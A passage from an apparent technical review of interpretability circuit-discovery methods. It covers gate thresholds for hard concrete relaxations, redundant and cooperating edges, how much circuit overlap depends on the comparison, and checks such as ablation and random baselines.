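- Keep every gate whose noise-free value is above 0. Louizos and colleagues compute this value as 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It is positive when σ(log α) is above 1/12, which means log α > −2.40.
- Keep every gate that is more likely to be open than closed. The probability of being open is σ(log α + 1.60), so this means log α > −1.60. Haider and colleagues use this rule.
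- Keep every gate that is more likely to equal exactly 1 than exactly 0. The two probabilities are σ(log α − 1.60) and σ(−log α − 1.60), so this means log α > 0. A cut-off of 0.5 on the noise-free value has the same effect.

The cut-offs of −2.40 and −1.60 differ only because the noise-free formula leaves out the temperature. Dividing log α by the temperature of 2/3 before applying the sigmoid would move the cut-off from −2.40 to −1.60.

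Here are the three rules applied to ten invented gates:

| Gate | log α | Samples at exactly 0 | Samples at exactly 1 | Noise-free value | Cut-offs that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.3% | 92% | 1.00 | −2.40, −1.60, 0 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.5% | 73% | 1.00 | −2.40, −1.60, 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 6% | 40% | 0.82 | −2.40, −1.60, 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 13% | 21% | 0.59 | −2.40, −1.60, 0 |
| E | −0.4 | 23% | 12% | 0.38 | −2.40, −1.60 |
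| F | −1.1 | 38% | 6% | 0.20 | −2.40, −1.60 |
| G | −1.9 | 57% | 3% | 0.06 | −2.40 |
| H | −2.2 | 65% | 2% | 0.02 | −2.40 |
| I | −3.0 | 80% | 1% | 0 | none |
| J | −5.2 | 97% | 0.1% | 0 | none |

The same training run gives a circuit of eight, six or four components. The largest and smallest of these circuits have a Jaccard similarity of only 50%, as low as that of some pairs of Edge Pruning circuits from different random seeds.

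Gate H shows why the cut-off of −2.40 suits compression better than circuit search. Louizos and colleagues keep each surviving gate at its noise-free value, so H would stay at 2% of full strength, which is nearly the same as removing it. A circuit search sets every surviving gate to 1, about fifty times H's noise-free value. H was at full strength in only 2% of training samples, so training provides very little evidence about what H does at that setting.

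One argument for the −1.60 cutoff is that the L0 penalty penalizes the expected number of open gates, which is 6.2 in this example, and the cutoff keeps six. The two counts won't always be this close. A thousand more gates like H would add 354 to the expected count, but the cutoff would keep none of them.

The other relaxations have a more obvious cut-off, at a gate parameter of zero or a probability of 0.5. Researchers often use a different one to get a circuit with a chosen size or loss, as Gao and colleagues did with their bisection search.

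### How gradient errors become selection errors

A biased or noisy gradient matters only if it moves a component to the wrong side of the cut-off. The table shows where this is likely. Inferred entries come from calculations on losses with a few gates, and measured entries come from experiments on trained or constructed networks.

| Kind of component | Relaxations that tend to lose it | Relaxations that tend to keep it | Basis |
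|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but real contributor | Gumbel gates at high temperature | Hard concrete gates that start half open | Inferred |
| Redundant backup | All four | Continuous sparsification, if the gates start equal and freeze early | Measured for hard concrete gates, inferred for the others |
| Components that matter only together | All four, if most gates start closed | All four, if the gates start open | Measured for hard concrete gates that start open, inferred for the others |
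| Component that is almost as useful at partial strength | Continuous sparsification | Straight-through, Gumbel and hard concrete gates | Inferred |
| Component whose gate closed early | Hard concrete gates; continuous sparsification once it is sharp | Thresholded gates with clamped parameters | Mostly inferred |

Removing a weak contributor often improves the objective. With λ = 0.001, for example, a hundred independent components that each lower the loss by 0.0008 should all be removed, even though this raises the loss by 0.08 in total. Estimator errors affect the components whose contributions are close to λ. With a linear loss, they push a half-open Gumbel gate at a temperature of 1 towards closing and a half-open hard concrete gate towards opening. Two relaxations can therefore agree on every strong component but disagree on many weak ones, with almost no difference in loss.

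Partial strength can cause a larger error when several components contribute to the same function. Suppose three heads feed a neuron that needs a combined input of 1, and any shortfall raises the loss steeply. One head at full strength is enough, but so are three heads at one third each. Under the L1 penalty of continuous sparsification, both solutions have a total penalty of λ. If the three gates start equal and stay equal, they settle at one third, and the final step function then removes all three, leaving the neuron without the input it needs. The expected L0 penalty discourages this solution. A hard concrete gate that averages one third is open in about 70% of samples, so three of them would have a total penalty of about 2.1λ.

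The usual way to keep gates from closing early is to start with all of them open. *ConSA* (2026) uses hard concrete gates to choose which heads of a language model keep full attention and which switch to attention over a limited window, which needs less computation. It starts every gate at log α = 5, so that the search begins from the original model and switches a head only if doing so doesn't raise the loss too much. The gates change slowly at first. With the standard settings, each gate equals exactly 1 in 97% of samples, so the loss affects its parameter in only about 3% of them, and the penalty's slope is a hundred times smaller than at log α = 0. If training is too short, it will probably keep too many components.

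### AND, OR and ADDER edges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on redundant and cooperating components in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They sort the edges that lead into the same component by how their effects combine. AND edges have an effect only if all of them are intact, OR edges keep their full effect as long as one remains, and the effects of ADDER edges add up.

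On the task of choosing the right name, a pair of AND edges in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.50 on the KL divergence. Removing one edge cut this to 0.02 or 0.04, depending on which edge was removed. For a pair of OR edges, removing one edge reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.27. For an ADDER pair, it reduced the effect from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36.

The edges a search finds depend on its starting point. Most circuit searches use *noising*, which runs the model on the real prompt and replaces activations with those from an altered prompt. Cutting one AND edge then does obvious damage, while cutting one OR edge does almost none. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores activations from the real one, so restoring a single OR edge has a visible effect but restoring a single AND edge doesn't.

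The study compares three families of search and tests one method from each. With noising, it concludes that they find the following:

| Search | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ACDC) | all | some | all |
| Linear estimation (attribution patching) | all | none | all |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning, with hard concrete gates) | all | some | all |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked this in a one-layer transformer with two heads with constant outputs. A later unit combines the outputs as an AND, an OR or a sum. For the OR, ACDC and Edge Pruning each kept one head, and attribution patching found neither, because it scores each head while the other is still on. ACDC's search order and Edge Pruning's initial mask values determined which head each method kept.

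The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR group. Keeping only one edge per OR group is therefore correct under a size penalty, and a missing backup edge is not evidence of a bad estimator.

The study combines noising with denoising to recover the backups. On the name task, removing a 500-edge circuit found by Edge Pruning caused a KL divergence of 0.67 when the search used noising alone and 0.94 when it used both. The circuit from the combined search therefore contained more of what the model relies on. The circuits from the two searches were about equally faithful.

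The combined search was also more repeatable. Across 30 random seeds, with 1,000 edges per circuit, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for attribution patching. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to OR edges. However, Edge Pruning's combined mask is the average of two separately trained masks, so some of its improvement could come from averaging, which reduces noise with or without OR edges.

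One of the study's results seems to contradict the table. In the combined Edge Pruning circuits, AND edges were about as scarce as OR edges, and ADDER edges made up roughly 60% of a 1,000-edge circuit for the name task. The study attributes the scarcity of AND edges to each of two such edges accounting for only half of their joint effect, so that training suppresses both gates. This doesn't fit a noising search, where cutting either edge destroys the whole effect and the gradient for each gate reflects that. Averaging is again a more likely cause, because only ADDER edges score high in both masks. AND edges score high only in the noising mask, and OR edges only in the denoising mask.

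The labels are also approximate, because an edge counts as ADDER whenever both searches find it. If noising keeps one edge of an OR pair and denoising keeps both, the shared edge is wrongly labeled ADDER.

### Overlap depends on how one compares

Researchers often use the overlap between two circuits as evidence that two models, or two training runs, share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how much such claims depend on the analysis. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, some with ordinary dense weights and some with most weights fixed at zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit from each model. For the most compact kind, they trained hard concrete gates and rounded them at 0.5.

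One study compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, using the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The two sets of heads had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.67, but this was mostly due to how ties were broken. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke these ties by head number, which favours the same heads in both models. Breaking the ties at random reduced the similarity to 0.03, although the circuits were unchanged. An earlier abstract of the study had described the set of selected heads as stable.

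Ties can affect learned masks too. Hard concrete gates often have a noise-free value of exactly 1, and thresholded parameters can collect at the limit of their allowed range. If a researcher keeps the top k components and the cutoff falls within a group of tied components, which of them are kept depends on the order in which the program stores them.

Groups of connections overlapped little between the dense and sparse models. Their similarity was 0.16, close to the 0.15 for random draws weighted by the connections' scores. Even a high similarity can be close to chance when there are few groups to choose from. Two extractions from the same sparse model had a similarity of about 0.8, but random selections from the available groups reached 0.75 to 0.77.

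The pruning threshold also changed Sheng and Fu's conclusion about which models had the largest circuits. They compared models that had different training before reinforcement learning. Models first trained on a full curriculum had the largest circuits when a circuit's loss was limited to 0.04, but models first trained only on single-rule proofs had the largest at limits from 0.08 to 0.20. The result at 0.04 is the least reliable, because only 30% of the searches met that limit. The other searches returned the lowest-loss circuit they had tried.

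### Checks that separate a finding from an artefact

A soft mask can have a much lower loss than the binary circuit it rounds to. In the example with three heads at one third each, the soft loss is perfect and the binary circuit fails. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) treats such damage from rounding as typical, and trains its soft masks to make the same predictions as their binary versions. A simpler precaution is to round the gates before every evaluation and score the resulting circuit on prompts that the search has not used. For the ten gates above, this would mean scoring the circuits with four, six and eight components. If all three do equally well, gates E to H can be removed.

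Repeated runs show which components depend on chance, but the result depends on how the runs are combined. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran a search with hard Gumbel gates on the name task from 20 random starting points. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them.

This result overstates the disagreement between runs, because requiring an edge to appear in every run is a very strict test. An edge that each run keeps with a probability of 80% has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. Random circuits of the same size would have covered about 15,000 different edges, more than twice as many as the search did. The runs therefore overlapped much more than random circuits would, but they were still far from converging on a single circuit.

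Reporting how often each component appears is more informative than keeping only those found in most runs. A cutoff such as Nguyen and colleagues' rule of 8 runs in 10 would drop interchangeable components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the result is. The procedure in *Certified Circuits* (2026) achieves high stability. It uses 1,000 deletion masks in each run, and any two of its 40 seeds gave circuits with an overlap above 0.95, even for the least stable of 100 image classes.

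Noise and starting values need separate tests, because a noise-free search whose gates all start at the same value can repeat itself almost exactly. The training loss also needs its own test. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the name task with two different losses and the same relaxation. The two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when Edge Pruning was trained to match the full model's predictions, and 0.06 when it was trained only on the right answer.

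The threshold is worth sweeping separately, with circuits compared at equal size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran attribution-based circuit searches on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Much of this disagreement must come from differences in size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and two circuits of those sizes can share at most 0.1% of their edges, even if one contains the other.

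At equal size, 27% of circuit pairs still differed in whether they placed the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, however, because they also answered different examples correctly, with agreement barely above chance.

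Borderline components need direct ablation, which means switching each one on and off with every other gate at its final binary setting and comparing the change in loss with λ. For gates E to H, this takes five evaluations, one of the current circuit and one with each gate flipped. Correcting one gate may alter the loss changes for the others, which then have to be measured again. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lists the absence of redundant edges as one of three properties of an ideal circuit, and this test would reveal any edge that is redundant on its own.

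Testing components one at a time can miss useful ones, because two cooperating heads that are both off each look useless when tested alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three edges in GPT-2 small whose removal one at a time left accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two of them reduced it to about 31%. Testing all pairs among 100 borderline components takes 4,950 evaluations, which is feasible for a small model, but testing all pairs of edges in the graph is not.

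Direct ablation can also test a ranking as a whole. Sheng and Fu ablated each of the 1,024 heads in two of their models and listed the 100 with the largest effects on each of nine tasks. Of the 90 heads selected by number of connections, 31 were on these lists in the dense model and 46 in the sparse one. Random selection would have given about 9. The ranking was informative, but about half or more of the heads it selected were not among those with the largest effects.

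Random masks of the same size as the circuit show how much overlap and accuracy to expect from size alone. Two random circuits that each keep a fraction f of the components have a Jaccard similarity of about f/(2 − f), which is 1.5% when f is 3% and 33% when f is 50%. The random masks should also match the circuit's distribution over layers and component types.

A circuit for a different task is a harder baseline than a random circuit. Sheng and Fu kept only the components that their dense models used for simple proof rules, and tested these circuits on proofs that combine the rules. Circuits for the rules a proof combined preserved 93% of the model's predictions, compared with 30% for matched random circuits. Circuits for other rules preserved 77%, so most of the advantage over random circuits came from components that the tasks share.
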